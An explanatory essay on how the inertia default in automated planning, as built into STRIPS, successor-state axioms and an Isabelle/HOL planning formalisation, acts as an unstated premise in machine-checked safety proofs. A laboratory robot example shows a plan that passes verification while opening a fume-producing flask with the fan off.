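# Inertia defaults as unstated premises in proofs that a plan is safe

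## What does it mean to prove a plan safe, and what is an inertia default?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a course of action before anyone carries it out. The program receives a description of the present situation, a goal, and a list of available actions that states what each one changes. It returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. Where a bad plan could hurt someone, engineers may want a mathematical proof that the plan never passes through a dangerous state, not just a few good trial runs.

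Such a proof is based on a description of the world that leaves nearly everything out. An engineer describing what happens when a pump starts will mention the pump but not the colour of the walls or the position of the furniture. Planning systems need a rule for the things nobody mentioned, and the usual rule, called the inertia default, is that they stay as they were. Safety proofs rely on this default at almost every step but rarely include it among their stated assumptions.

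### A plan for a small laboratory

A robot arm at a laboratory bench operates an extractor fan, a vacuum pump and a flask of solvent that gives off harmful fumes. An engineer models the bench with three properties, fanOn, pumpOn and flaskOpen, each of which is true or false at any moment. A property that can change over time is called a *fluent*. A *state* gives a value to every fluent, so this bench has eight possible states. It starts with all three fluents false.

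An *action* takes the bench from one state to the next. The robot can switch on the fan, which makes fanOn true; switch on the pump, which makes pumpOn true; and open the flask, which makes flaskOpen true. The *plan* is to perform these three actions in that order.

The fluents, the actions and what each action changes make up the *world model*, the formal description of how actions affect the world. The *safety specification* formally states which states, or which whole histories of states, are acceptable. Here it requires the fan to be on whenever the flask is open (flaskOpen → fanOn), which rules out the two of the eight states where the flask is open and the fan is off. The last component is a *verifier*, a program that uses the model to check the plan against the specification. For a bench this small, it can compute the states one after another.

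| After this step | fanOn in the model | pumpOn in the model | flaskOpen in the model | The actual fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | false | off |
| Switch on the fan | true | false | false | on |
| Switch on the pump | true | true | false | **off** |
| Open the flask | true | true | true | **off** |

No state in the model breaks the specification, so the plan passes verification. In reality, the fan and the pump share a circuit that cannot carry both, so starting the pump stops the fan. The robot then opens the solvent with no extraction running.

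The verifier has made no mistake. Its proof holds *relative to the model*, meaning that if the bench behaves as the model describes, the flask is never open without the fan. That conditional is true, but the bench doesn't behave as the model describes. The error is hard to find because every line the engineer wrote is correct, including the line that says switching on the pump makes pumpOn true. The error is in the row for the pump, where fanOn is still "true" only because the description of the pump omits the fan. A *persistence claim* is one instance of the inertia default, stating that a particular fluent keeps its value through a particular action. The false persistence claim here is that fanOn stays true when the pump starts. Even this small proof uses several such claims, and a proof checker makes it possible to count them.

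The bench follows the conventions of classical planning. As Nau (2025) describes them in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, these include a finite, static world with one actor, no simultaneous actions and no uncertainty. In a static world, nothing changes unless the actor changes it, but an action can still change more than its description lists. The fan stops because of something the robot did, so assuming a static world does not rule this out.

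### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs with this structure. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee that other people can audit. A verifier produces this guarantee from a world model and a safety specification. Under their definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and overestimate them where feasible. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, runs a programme with a similar approach called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to build specialised AI systems because general ones were improving so fast, and shifted its effort to a broad toolkit for verification.

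Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right in general but not entirely true of the bench. The engineer's model lists what each action changes, but the assumption that starting the pump does not affect the fan is unstated. An auditor who reads every line and correctly finds it true will therefore miss the fault. By the proposal's definition, the model is deficient because it omits an effect that bears on the specification, but the verifier cannot detect the omission because it has only the model to work from.

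The people who run the British programme are aware of something similar. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann wants tools that help people audit both, including any hidden assumptions.

### The telephone plan

The inertia default grew out of a failed proof. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove by logic that the plan of looking up someone's number in the telephone book and then dialling it would work. They used the situation calculus, in which each action leads from one situation to another and every fact is labelled with the situation in which it holds. They wrote formulas, later called *effect axioms*, for what looking up and dialling achieve.

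Schubert (1990) recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* that the proof failed even though all the initial conditions were favourable. The caller had a telephone and a phone book, and the other person was at home. But the axioms did not rule out that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear, leaving nothing to dial with.

Classical logic doesn't assume that things stay the same unless an action changes them, so a formula about what an action does change leaves open what else it might change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the standard illustration, in which someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Given one formula for painting and one for moving, a reader expects a blue object in the garden. But the formulas imply only that the object is in the garden, because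 they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour again.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired their proof by adding to the axiom about looking up a number that the caller still has the telephone and that the other person stays in the same place. A formula of this kind, which states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, is a *frame axiom*. The repair works, but McCarthy and Hayes disliked it, partly because it was ad hoc and partly because of the number of axioms it could require. With *n* actions and *m* fluents, a modeller might have to write *mn* frame axioms, one for each pair of an action and a fluent.

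The real number is slightly less than *mn*, because some of the pairs are effects. Suppose a warehouse model has 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, and each action changes five fluents. Then 500 of the 100,000 pairs are effects, and the modeller must write a frame axiom for each of the other 99,500. The *frame problem*, in its original technical sense, is how to describe what actions do without writing out all of these axioms.

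Schubert also objects that many frame axioms are implausible, which matters more for safety than how many there are. In a world with other people in it, the caller cannot be sure that the other party will stay at home while the caller looks through the book, or that all the caller's belongings will stay where they are. Writing the axioms out does not make them true, but it lets readers dispute each one. If the engineer had been required to write "switching on the pump leaves fanOn unchanged", an electrician reading the list might have crossed it out.

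### One rule in place of the list

Modellers usually avoid writing frame axioms by adopting a single general rule, the *inertia default*, under which a fluent keeps its value through an action unless the model specifies that the action changes it. McCarthy and Hayes sketched this rule themselves in 1969. With it, the warehouse modeller writes only 500 effects.

Researchers often call the underlying idea the common sense law of inertia. The abstract *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (September 1985) states it as "Generally, things remain as they were". The word "generally" is needed because the law has exceptions, and nobody can list them in advance. In the painting example, moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, but someone might move it into a pot of paint.

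Ordinary logic copes badly with rules like this. Adding a formula to a classical theory can only add conclusions and never withdraws one, so a frame axiom that met an exception would produce a contradiction. In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter proposed a kind of rule that can give way. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, explains it with three people and a room. Alice is inside, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob walks in. Reiter's rule permits the conclusion that Alice is still inside, so long as nothing else in the theory contradicts it. A mirror-image rule keeps Carol outside. No such rule keeps Bob outside, because the theory includes the fact that whoever enters a room is then in it. (Absences persist in just the same way as presences, then, and the laboratory flask stays shut by default until the robot opens it.)

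Planning systems mostly use more rigid versions of the rule, such as STRIPS operators and successor-state axioms, which turn "not mentioned" into "unchanged" by fixed procedures. In all of them, only information in the model can override the default. Even if the wall contains a shared circuit, the conclusion that the fan keeps running remains until the engineer adds that circuit to the model. This is why it helps little that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". The solution lets logicians state inertia briefly and get the conclusions that common sense expects, but it was never meant to establish whether those conclusions are true of a particular bench.

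The standard justification for the rule is that most actions leave most things as they were. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked this justification in 1987. Some actions, such as setting off a bomb, change a great deal, and whether most things stay the same depends on which properties one counts. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. If properties like that count, switching the refrigerator off changes every particle in the universe, because each one stops being a fridgeon.

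Planning researchers have mostly dismissed this worry, with some justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* replies that a modeller picks a fairly small set of fluents that seem important, much as a statistician picks variables, and nobody would pick fridgeons. This answers the refrigerator example but may not settle the worry, because a small set of important fluents is not a random sample of what exists. The engineer chose fanOn and pumpOn because both matter to the same job on the same bench, which is also roughly why they ended up on the same circuit.

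The same encyclopedia entry gives an everyday example that suggests the rule is more reliable in some cases than others. If you put $20 in your wallet, put the wallet in your pocket and go shopping, the money will almost certainly still be there afterward. If you leave the $20 on the shop counter during the same trip, it may well be gone. The persistence claim, that the money stays where it was, is the same in both cases, but other people can reach the money more easily on the counter. A model with only one fluent, for the money's location, cannot represent that difference.

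### Indirect effects, outside events and failed actions

What happened to the fan is an *indirect effect*, a change that follows from an action through some other change or constraint, here the limit on what the circuit can carry. The problem of representing such effects is called the *ramification problem*. A well-known example is a suitcase with two locks, which is open exactly when both locks are open. If the left lock is already open, opening the right one also opens the suitcase. No action opened the suitcase directly, so under a naive inertia default it stays shut, and the modeller has to make the constraint override the default.

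An *exogenous event* is a change caused by something other than the planned actions, such as a colleague switching off the fan at the wall while the robot attends to the pump. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the example of a robot that moves to a new location while mail arrives. The new state combines both changes, and the result can depend on which came first. Modellers often leave such events out because working out the joint effects of every action with every event is impractical.

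The *qualification problem* concerns the unlisted conditions that stop an action from working. McCarthy's example was the generalisation that turning the ignition key starts the car, which fails if the battery is flat. The telephone plan can fail in the same way, since someone may have torn out the page with the number on it, or the line may be dead. On the bench, the fan's motor might have burnt out, so that the robot flips the switch and fanOn never becomes true. This would also defeat the safety proof, but because a change that the model lists fails to happen, whereas the shared circuit causes a change that the model does not list.

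The same fault can cause either a qualification problem or an indirect effect. Suppose the robot had started the pump first and the fan second. Because the circuit was overloaded, the fan might have failed to start, which is a qualification problem, or the fan might have started and the pump shut off, which is again an indirect effect.

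## How do STRIPS and successor-state axioms turn "not mentioned" into "unchanged"?

In the late 1960s, a group at the Stanford Research Institute was building Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room. Shakey needed a planner, and a colleague's attempt to plan purely by logical proof had run into the frame problem. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that they were frustrated with the logic and wanted a planner that worked, so they looked for "ad hoc" ways to represent what an action does. Most planning research used the resulting representation for many years.

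### The STRIPS update rule

STRIPS keeps a database of formulas that describe the current state. A *STRIPS operator* describes an action by a precondition, which must hold before the robot can act, a *delete list* of facts that the action makes false, and an *add list* of facts that it makes true. When they introduced the system, Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, gave the example of pushing a box from one place to another. The precondition is that the robot and the box are both at the first place. The delete list removes those two facts, and the add list puts the robot and the box at the second place. The program makes these changes and carries everything else over:

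new state = (old state − delete list) + add list

In the simplest version of STRIPS, a state is just the set of fluents that are true, and any fluent outside the set counts as false. The laboratory pump then has this operator:

| Part of the operator | Switch on the pump |
|---|---|
| Precondition | none |
| Delete list | empty |
| Add list | pumpOn |

After the robot switches on the fan, the state is {fanOn}. The next operator deletes nothing and adds pumpOn, which gives {fanOn, pumpOn}. The operator does not mention the fan, so fanOn stays in the state. Likewise, the flask stays shut because flaskOpen was not in the state and the operator did not add it.

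A correct operator would have fanOn on its delete list, and that entry alone would make the model reject the dangerous plan instead of passing it. But an empty delete list looks the same whether the engineer traced the wiring and found no connection or never thought about the wiring.

In Fikes and Nilsson's original definition, the delete list contained whatever "might no longer be true" after the action, and a formula missing from the database was unproved rather than false. An engineer who doubted the circuit could therefore have deleted fanOn. STRIPS could not then have proved that the fan was running, and the safety proof would have failed. In the simple version, deleting fanOn means claiming that the fan stops, so the engineer cannot express doubt.

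In a 1993 retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson defined the "STRIPS assumption" as the assumption that an operator affects only what its two lists mention. They added that the system also assumed that nothing changed except as a result of the planned actions. These assumptions are separate. The shared circuit violates the first because it makes the pump's lists incomplete, whereas a colleague who switched off the fan at the wall would violate the second and defeat the plan even if the lists were accurate. Fikes and Nilsson called their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and Lifschitz provided a satisfactory semantics years after STRIPS was introduced.

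### When a true fact does damage

Fikes and Nilsson knew from the start that nobody could write every delete list by hand. The program might derive from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and store that conclusion. If the robot then pushes one box away, the operator deletes the box's old position but not the stored conclusion. They therefore made operators update only primitive facts, such as positions. The program records which primitive facts each derived fact depends on, and stops relying on the derived fact once any of them is deleted.

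This protects only the dependencies that somebody has recorded. McCarthy's *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985) credits Lifschitz with observing that adding a true fact to a working STRIPS database can make it go wrong. Suppose the engineer adds circuitIdle, meaning that nothing on the circuit is drawing power. The fact is true at the start, but no existing operator deletes it. After the robot switches on the fan, the database contains both fanOn and circuitIdle. If it also contains the rule that a running fan draws power, it is now inconsistent, and a theorem prover can derive anything from it, including that the flask is safe to open.

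In ordinary deduction, by contrast, adding a true premise to other true premises never leads to a false conclusion. McCarthy regarded the instability as a defect of any system that updates its facts other than by deduction. The same note expresses the STRIPS rule as a single logical axiom: if the precondition holds, a fact is in the database after an action exactly when the action adds it, or it was there before and the action does not delete it. Six years later Reiter published a general way to derive axioms of almost this form from a list of effects.

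### Reiter's derivation

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, subtitled the method "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, set out the derivation in steps that are easy to follow with the fan. In the situation calculus, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, and fanOn(s) means that the fan is on in s. Suppose the robot can also switch the fan off. The engineer begins with the effect axioms for fanOn:

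a = switchOnFan → fanOn(do(a, s))

a = switchOffFan → ¬fanOn(do(a, s))

Both are true, and neither implies anything about the pump. The engineer now makes the *completeness assumption*, which is that the effect axioms cover every condition under which any action changes this fluent. If so, every change must have one of the listed causes:

¬fanOn(s) ∧ fanOn(do(a, s)) → a = switchOnFan

fanOn(s) ∧ ¬fanOn(do(a, s)) → a = switchOffFan

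These are *explanation closure* axioms, which list every action that could have caused a given change. Under the second, if the fan was on before an action and off after it, the action must have been switching the fan off. Equivalently, a running fan keeps running through every other action. Brachman and Levesque therefore describe closure axioms as frame axioms in disguise.

The last step combines all four formulas into one. It requires that no action makes the fluent both true and false in the same situation, and that actions with different names are different actions. The result is the *successor-state axiom* for fanOn:

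fanOn(do(a, s)) ↔ a = switchOnFan ∨ (fanOn(s) ∧ a ≠ switchOffFan)

In words, the fan is on after an action if and only if the action was switching it on, or the fan was already on and the action was not switching it off. The inertia default is in the clause in brackets. Because *a* stands for any action whatever, the engineer can substitute switchOnPump. Starting the pump is neither of the two named actions, so the axiom reduces to:

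fanOn(do(switchOnPump, s)) ↔ fanOn(s)

The false persistence claim is now a theorem. Its proof uses only one fact about the pump, that "switchOnPump" is a different name from "switchOnFan" and "switchOffFan".

In the warehouse model, which has 1,000 fluents and 500 effects, 1,000 successor-state axioms replace 99,500 frame axioms. Since there are only 500 effects, at least half of the successor-state axioms must state that no action ever changes the fluent.

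Thielscher (1999) explains in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that an engineer can also organise the same information by action. The axiom for the pump then expresses the STRIPS operator in logical notation: a fluent holds after the pump starts if and only if it is pumpOn or it held before.

### The assumption that leaves no formula behind

The completeness assumption is that the engineer's list of effect axioms has nothing missing. The model's language has terms for fans, pumps and flasks, but none for lists of formulas. The engineer therefore makes the assumption outside the logic, and only its consequences appear in the model.

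In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque follow the usual practice of stating the completeness assumption in English, while explaining Reiter's method, and leaving it out of the formal theory of action. The theory they describe contains axioms for the initial situation, preconditions, successor states and the distinctness of action names, plus some general axioms about situations. Two engineers could therefore hand over identical theories of a bench even if one had traced its wiring and the other had never looked at it, and a proof checker would treat both theories the same way.

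The assumption also changes what happens when the engineer forgets an effect. Suppose the engineer forgets that the pump stops the fan. With only the effect axioms, the theory doesn't determine whether the fan keeps running, and the safety proof fails much as the telephone proof did. With the assumption added, the theory entails, falsely, that the pump doesn't stop the fan. Brachman and Levesque count "no inadvertent omissions" among the advantages of generating frame axioms automatically. The procedure does generate every frame axiom, but it also turns every omitted effect into a wrong one.

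To repair this, the engineer has to build the missing fact about the circuit into the successor-state axiom for fanOn. Bacchus and colleagues warn that general constraints can contain hidden effects, which make the completeness assumption false. Suppose the engineer adds the true constraint that the fan and the pump are never both on, but leaves the successor-state axioms alone. If the robot can perform both actions, the theory now contradicts itself at the second step of the plan. A consistency check would catch this, but a program that only searches for a proof of safety would find one, because anything follows from a contradiction. Later researchers worked out how to build some kinds of constraint into successor-state axioms.

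Even a complete list of causes would not be enough if something happened besides the planned action. Weber (1990), in *The Myth of Domain-Independent Persistence*, traces this problem to the notation. The expression do(switchOnPump, s) refers to the one situation that results from starting the pump, so nothing else can have contributed to it. To prove that nobody switched off the fan in the meantime, a reasoner needs only the fact that starting the pump and switching off the fan are different actions. Weber points out that one could then prevent any event by doing something else, so Joshua could keep the sun from setting by holding his hands in the air.

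Whether this second assumption is reasonable depends on who else is around. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, give the example of a robot that opens a door. The robot can safely conclude that the door stays open until it closes it if the building is empty, but not if the building is occupied, even though the successor-state axiom for the door is the same.

### Explanation closure as a fact about the domain

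Explanation closure is older than Reiter's method. Haas (1987), in *The Case for Domain-Specific Frame Axioms*, proposed axioms of this kind, and Schubert developed and named the idea in 1990. In their version, the modeller writes each closure axiom as a fact about the domain instead of generating it by a procedure. One such axiom might say that a robot stops holding an object only by putting it down or dropping it. If the robot stopped holding a box by walking across the room, then walking would have to be an act of putting down or dropping. Walking is neither, so the robot still holds the box.

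Schubert kept closure axioms separate from effect axioms because people often know what can cause a change without knowing exactly when it will. Suppose a modeller knows that a fragile object breaks when the robot drops it, and that nothing breaks unless the robot drops it. The robot drops a cup, and nobody knows whether the cup is fragile. Schubert's axioms correctly imply neither that the cup broke nor that it survived. A method that assumes as little change as possible concludes, without any evidence about the cup, that it is intact and therefore was not fragile, since a fragile cup would have broken.

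Reiter's axiom avoids that mistake because it makes the outcome depend on whether the cup is fragile and leaves that open. But automatically turning "if" into "only if" still produces a conclusion that is too strong. The modeller wrote that a dropped object breaks if it is fragile. The conversion adds that it breaks only if it is fragile, which implies that a sturdy cup will survive any fall, a claim the modeller never made and may not believe.

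The trouble is worse for spatial relations. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert 1994) describes a robot that moves next to an object. The robot may also end up next to other nearby objects, depending on details of its path that the model leaves out. The effect axiom covers only the object the robot was heading for, so the automatic "only if" rules out the others. An example from Schubert (1990) shows why this could matter. Of two adjacent windows, only the first has its blinds drawn, and there is a sniper across the street. A robot that goes to the first window should not assume that it will stay clear of the second.

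Under Schubert's deliberately weak closure axiom for this case, the robot comes to be next to an object only by going to that object or to something not far from it. The modeller can still prove that the robot has not ended up next to a cupboard across the room, but cannot determine whether it is next to the second window.

An engineer who suspects the wiring could write a similar axiom for the bench:

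fanOn(s) ∧ ¬fanOn(do(a, s)) → a = switchOffFan ∨ a = switchOnPump

This leaves open whether starting the pump stops the fan. The engineer can no longer prove from the model that the fan is running when the robot opens the flask, so the plan correctly fails verification. To express this with Reiter's axiom, the engineer would have to add another fluent, such as circuitOverloaded, and leave its value unknown.

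Schubert also showed how to combine these closure axioms with the speed of STRIPS. The program still copies unmentioned facts forward, but if the plan includes an action that the axioms list as a possible cause of a change, the program flags the affected fluent as questionable and stops assuming that it persists. The copied facts then follow deductively from the axioms, and anyone who doubts the result can dispute the axioms.

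If the engineer has forgotten about the circuit, a handwritten closure axiom that lists only switchOffFan is just as false as the automatic one. But the engineer is probably less likely to forget when writing the axiom by hand, because instead of asking what the pump does, they have to ask what could stop the fan, and losing power is an obvious answer. Schubert notes that people think of likely causes almost instantly. If the grass is wet, for example, they might think of rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow.

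Schubert accepts that such lists will sometimes be wrong and aims for practical certainty. If a wall painted blue dries green, the modeller corrects the effect axioms. If a prankster hiding in the closet has repainted the wall red, the modeller corrects the record of what happened. Making corrections afterwards is sensible for walls, but with the solvent, the modeller may discover that the list was wrong only after the room has filled with fumes.

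### A default that can give way

In the 1980s, the main alternative to these rigid forms of inertia was a default that new information could override. In *circumscription*, McCarthy's version, every fact persists through every action unless the fact is "abnormal" with respect to that action. The logic considers only models in which the set of abnormalities is as small as the axioms allow. Reiter's default rules, the kind that supported the conclusion that Alice was still in the room, can achieve much the same result.

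Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested these methods on a simple story, now known as the *Yale shooting problem*. (A revised version appeared as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).) A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, that a shot from a loaded gun kills, and that everything normal persists. They list no effects of waiting. Everyone expects the gun to stay loaded and the person to die, but the axioms have two minimal models:

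| | Gun after the wait | Person after the shot | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected model | loaded | dead | the person stops being alive when shot |
| Unexpected model | not loaded | alive | the gun stops being loaded during the wait |

In the unexpected model, the gun becomes unloaded for no reason, so the shot is harmless and the person stays alive. Each model contains exactly one abnormality, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both are minimal. Circumscription supports only conclusions that hold in every minimal model, so it cannot establish that the person dies. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in default logic and in McDermott's nonmonotonic logic.

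Minimising change went wrong because it treats all changes alike. The axioms give a cause for the death but not for the unloading, yet each counts as one abnormality. The same thing can happen on the bench if the robot starts the pump with the fan off and then opens the flask, under axioms where opening the flask without the fan fouls the air. In one minimal model, the fan stays off and the air becomes foul. In another, the fan comes on by itself when the pump starts, and the air stays clean. Because of that second model, the theory cannot prove that an obviously dangerous plan is dangerous.

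Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and Lifschitz devised a form of circumscription that could express this preference. The preference gives the expected answer for the gun. Hanks and McDermott replied that the answer now depended mainly on the preference, which needed its own justification. They also noted that the preference might be wrong if several years passed before the shot, since it would then be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

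Weber objects to searching for a general fix at all. The usual axioms contain nothing about how guns become unloaded or who is holding this one, so any answer a general mechanism gives is a guess. Weber instead adds facts about the situation, including that the agent holds the gun throughout and that nobody can unload a gun without holding it. It then follows by ordinary deduction that the gun stays loaded.

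A successor-state axiom also gives the expected answer. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it stays loaded and the shot kills the person. The axiom excludes the unexpected model because it allows a change only when the action is one of the listed causes.

The drawback is that new information cannot override the axiom. Suppose a sensor shows that the fan is off after the pump starts. In a default theory, the engineer can add the reading, and the conclusion that the fan kept running no longer follows. In Reiter's theory, the reading contradicts the axiom, and everything becomes provable until someone rewrites the axiom. Adding an effect axiom stating that the pump stops the fan does not help, because it contradicts the old successor-state axiom as soon as the pump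 starts with the fan on. The engineer has to revise the list of effects and derive the successor-state axiom again.

Compiling the default into an axiom also removes the label that marks which steps of a proof rely on inertia. In a circumscribed theory, the conclusion that the fan keeps running when the pump is switched on depends on a formula stating that fanOn is not abnormal with respect to that action. An auditor could collect the proof's persistence claims by searching for such formulas. In Reiter's theory, the same conclusion follows from the axiom for fanOn, which is also used to derive that switching on the fan turns it on, so nothing marks the step as a persistence claim. Some later action languages keep a coarser label by having the modeller declare which fluents are inertial.

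## Where does the premise sit in a machine-checked proof?

In 1987, after researchers had used STRIPS for sixteen years, Vladimir Lifschitz worked out what must be true of the world for its update rule to give correct answers. One of his conditions is the inertia default, written as a requirement on the real action. Three decades later, two computer scientists formalized the theorem so that a computer could check it, and used it to prove a version for today's standard planning language. That version's assumptions do not include the requirement. Every step in the derivation is valid, and the requirement is missing because of a single definition.

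### Lifschitz's condition

Lifschitz keeps the operator apart from the action. The operator is a piece of text, consisting of a precondition, a delete list and an add list. The action is what happens, which Lifschitz represents as a function from the state before to the state after. (The function is *partial*, meaning that it gives no result for states in which nobody could carry out the action.)

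An operator is *sound* relative to an action if, in every state where the precondition is true, the agent can carry out the action, everything on the add list is true afterwards, and every true atom not on the delete list stays true. An *atom* is a single fact with no "and", "or" or "not" in it, such as fanOn.

The theorem extends soundness from single operators to whole plans. Suppose the initial database is true of the initial state and every operator in the plan is sound. If STRIPS accepts the plan, then the agent can carry out the real actions in order, and the final database STRIPS computes is true of the resulting state.

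The persistence condition has to be limited to atoms. The compound sentence "the pump is off or the flask is open" is true at the start and isn't on any delete list, but starting the pump is supposed to make it false. If every true sentence had to persist, hardly any useful operators would be sound.

Soundness also explains why adding the true fact circuitIdle could ruin a working database. Once circuitIdle is one of the atoms, the operator for switching on the fan has to preserve it or delete it. The operator does neither, so it is no longer sound, even though it hasn't changed. An engineer who adds a fluent to a model therefore has to check every existing operator again.

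### The theorem in Isabelle/HOL

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program for writing definitions and proofs that a computer can check. Every theorem has to pass through a small kernel that implements the rules of logic, so a bug elsewhere in the program can make a correct proof fail but cannot let a false theorem through. Abdulaziz and Lammich used it in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018) for what was, to their knowledge, the first formalisation of STRIPS in any theorem prover. They later released the files as *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (2020), which includes Lifschitz's theorem in the file *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*.

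The file defines soundness for a single operator as sound_opr. This definition relates an operator to a function f, which takes a state and returns the next one. For every state in which the operator's precondition is true, f must give a result, and that result must meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the operator for switching on the pump, where f is the behaviour of the real bench.

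| Condition in sound_opr | What it requires of the pump | True of the real bench? |
|---|---|---|
| A true atom that is not on the delete list stays true | A running fan keeps running, and an open flask stays open | **No**, the fan stops |
| A false atom that is not on the add list stays false | A stopped fan stays off, and a shut flask stays shut | Yes |
| An atom on the add list is true afterwards | The pump is on | Yes |
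| An atom on the delete list but not the add list is false afterwards | Nothing, because the delete list is empty | Yes |

Abdulaziz and Lammich added the condition about false atoms to Lifschitz's definition because their preconditions, unlike his, can contain "not". If an operator requires that the flask is not open, a flask that came open by itself would block the action, so the proof must also establish that false atoms stay false.

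A second definition, sound_system, collects the assumptions about the whole problem. It requires the initial database to consist of atoms and to be true of the initial state when every missing atom counts as false. It also requires every operator in a given set to be sound relative to its own action. The main theorem, STRIPS_sema_sound, assumes that sound_system holds, that the plan uses only operators from that set, and that STRIPS accepts the plan. It concludes, as Lifschitz did, that the agent can carry out the actions in order and that the final database is true of the final state.

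The proof is by induction on the length of the plan. An empty plan changes nothing, so there is nothing to prove. For a longer plan, the database is true of the initial state and implies the first operator's precondition, so the precondition is true there too. Soundness then guarantees a next state. The proof then shows that everything in the updated database is true of that state. A fact that the operator added is true by the condition on the add list, and a fact that STRIPS copied forward is true by the condition on persistence. Missing atoms need a similar argument with the other two conditions. The induction hypothesis then covers the rest of the plan, which is one step shorter.

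So the proof uses persistence at every step, for every fact that STRIPS copies forward, and the theorem assumes persistence. To apply STRIPS_sema_sound to the real bench, an engineer would have to assume that the pump operator is sound relative to what the pump does. When unfolded, that assumption includes the claim that a running fan keeps running. That claim is false, so the theorem gives no guarantee about this plan.

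### How the assumption disappears

Planners today mostly read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), whose simplest fragment is a version of STRIPS with typed objects and parameters. A PDDL file might describe "switch on device *x*" once, and a plan could then apply it to both the fan and the pump. Abdulaziz and Lammich wanted a soundness theorem for this language too. To derive it from STRIPS_sema_sound, they had to specify the function f that each operator describes.

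They built the function from the operator. Their definition, pddl_opr_to_act, takes a state and lists its true atoms. If the operator's precondition holds, the function applies the STRIPS update rule and returns the result as the next state. Otherwise it returns nothing. In Isabelle the rule takes one line, where s is the old state, a the add list and d the delete list:

apply_effect (Effect a d) s = (s − d) ∪ a

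With this choice of f, persistence is a fact about sets. A short lemma, not_dels_preserved, states that an atom in s but not in d is also in (s − d) ∪ a. Isabelle proves it automatically from a one-word instruction. For the pump, the lemma implies that fanOn is still in the computed state.

The theorem wf_plan_sound_system uses lemmas of this sort to prove that sound_system holds for any plan whose actions are *well-formed*, meaning roughly that they refer to declared actions and apply them to objects of the right types. The final theorem, wf_plan_soundness_theorem, then assumes only that a sequence of well-formed actions leads from the initial database to some final database under the PDDL rules. It concludes that the functions, applied in order, lead to a state in which the final database is true.

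Abdulaziz and Lammich could prove the persistence assumption, and so remove it, because f now stands for a second way of computing the model's next state, not for anything a pump does. The final theorem is about the model's own transitions, so it would hold even if the real pump stopped the fan, flooded the room or did nothing.

They do not claim otherwise, and they present the result as a sanity check, alongside a proof that running a well-typed plan never produces an ill-formed state. Showing that two independent formulations agree makes an error in their formal definitions less likely. Building f from the operator was the right choice for that purpose, and the general theorem, with its assumption intact, is in the same file. But a reader who saw only the soundness theorem for PDDL at the end of the file could wrongly take it to connect PDDL with the world.

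### What a verified validator establishes

The sanity check was a step towards a practical *plan validator*, a program that takes a planning problem and a proposed plan and reports whether the plan is valid. A plan is valid if each action's precondition holds when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that their validator accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid. Isabelle generates the program's code from the verified definitions. The proof does not cover the command-line interface or the parser that reads the PDDL files, so users have to trust both.

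Abdulaziz and Lammich found bugs in both of the unverified validators they tested, so a proof about a validator is worthwhile even though validators look simple. VAL, the most widely used, can treat different atoms as the same. If an action requires P to hold of the objects OA and OB, VAL accepts a state in which P holds of O and AOB instead, apparently because the names run together into the same letters. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepts. VAL also sometimes rejects a valid plan that contains an action with no precondition, and none of the three actions on the laboratory bench has a precondition. The other validator, INVAL, can run forever on problems whose types depend on each other in a circle.

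None of these bugs had shown up on the standard competition benchmarks, although VAL crashed on 111 of the instances. The verified program was about as fast as VAL and much faster than INVAL. Its specification is also much shorter. By Abdulaziz and Lammich's count, defining what it means to apply an action takes 75 lines in VAL, 23 in INVAL and 3 in Isabelle. The inertia default is one of those three lines, which a sceptical reader can check by eye.

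A validator checks the goal only at the end, but the bench's safety specification, flaskOpen → fanOn, has to hold throughout. The engineer can therefore add the specification to every action's precondition and to the goal, since the verified validator supports implications in both places. The validator would then test the specification in all four states of the plan and accept the plan.

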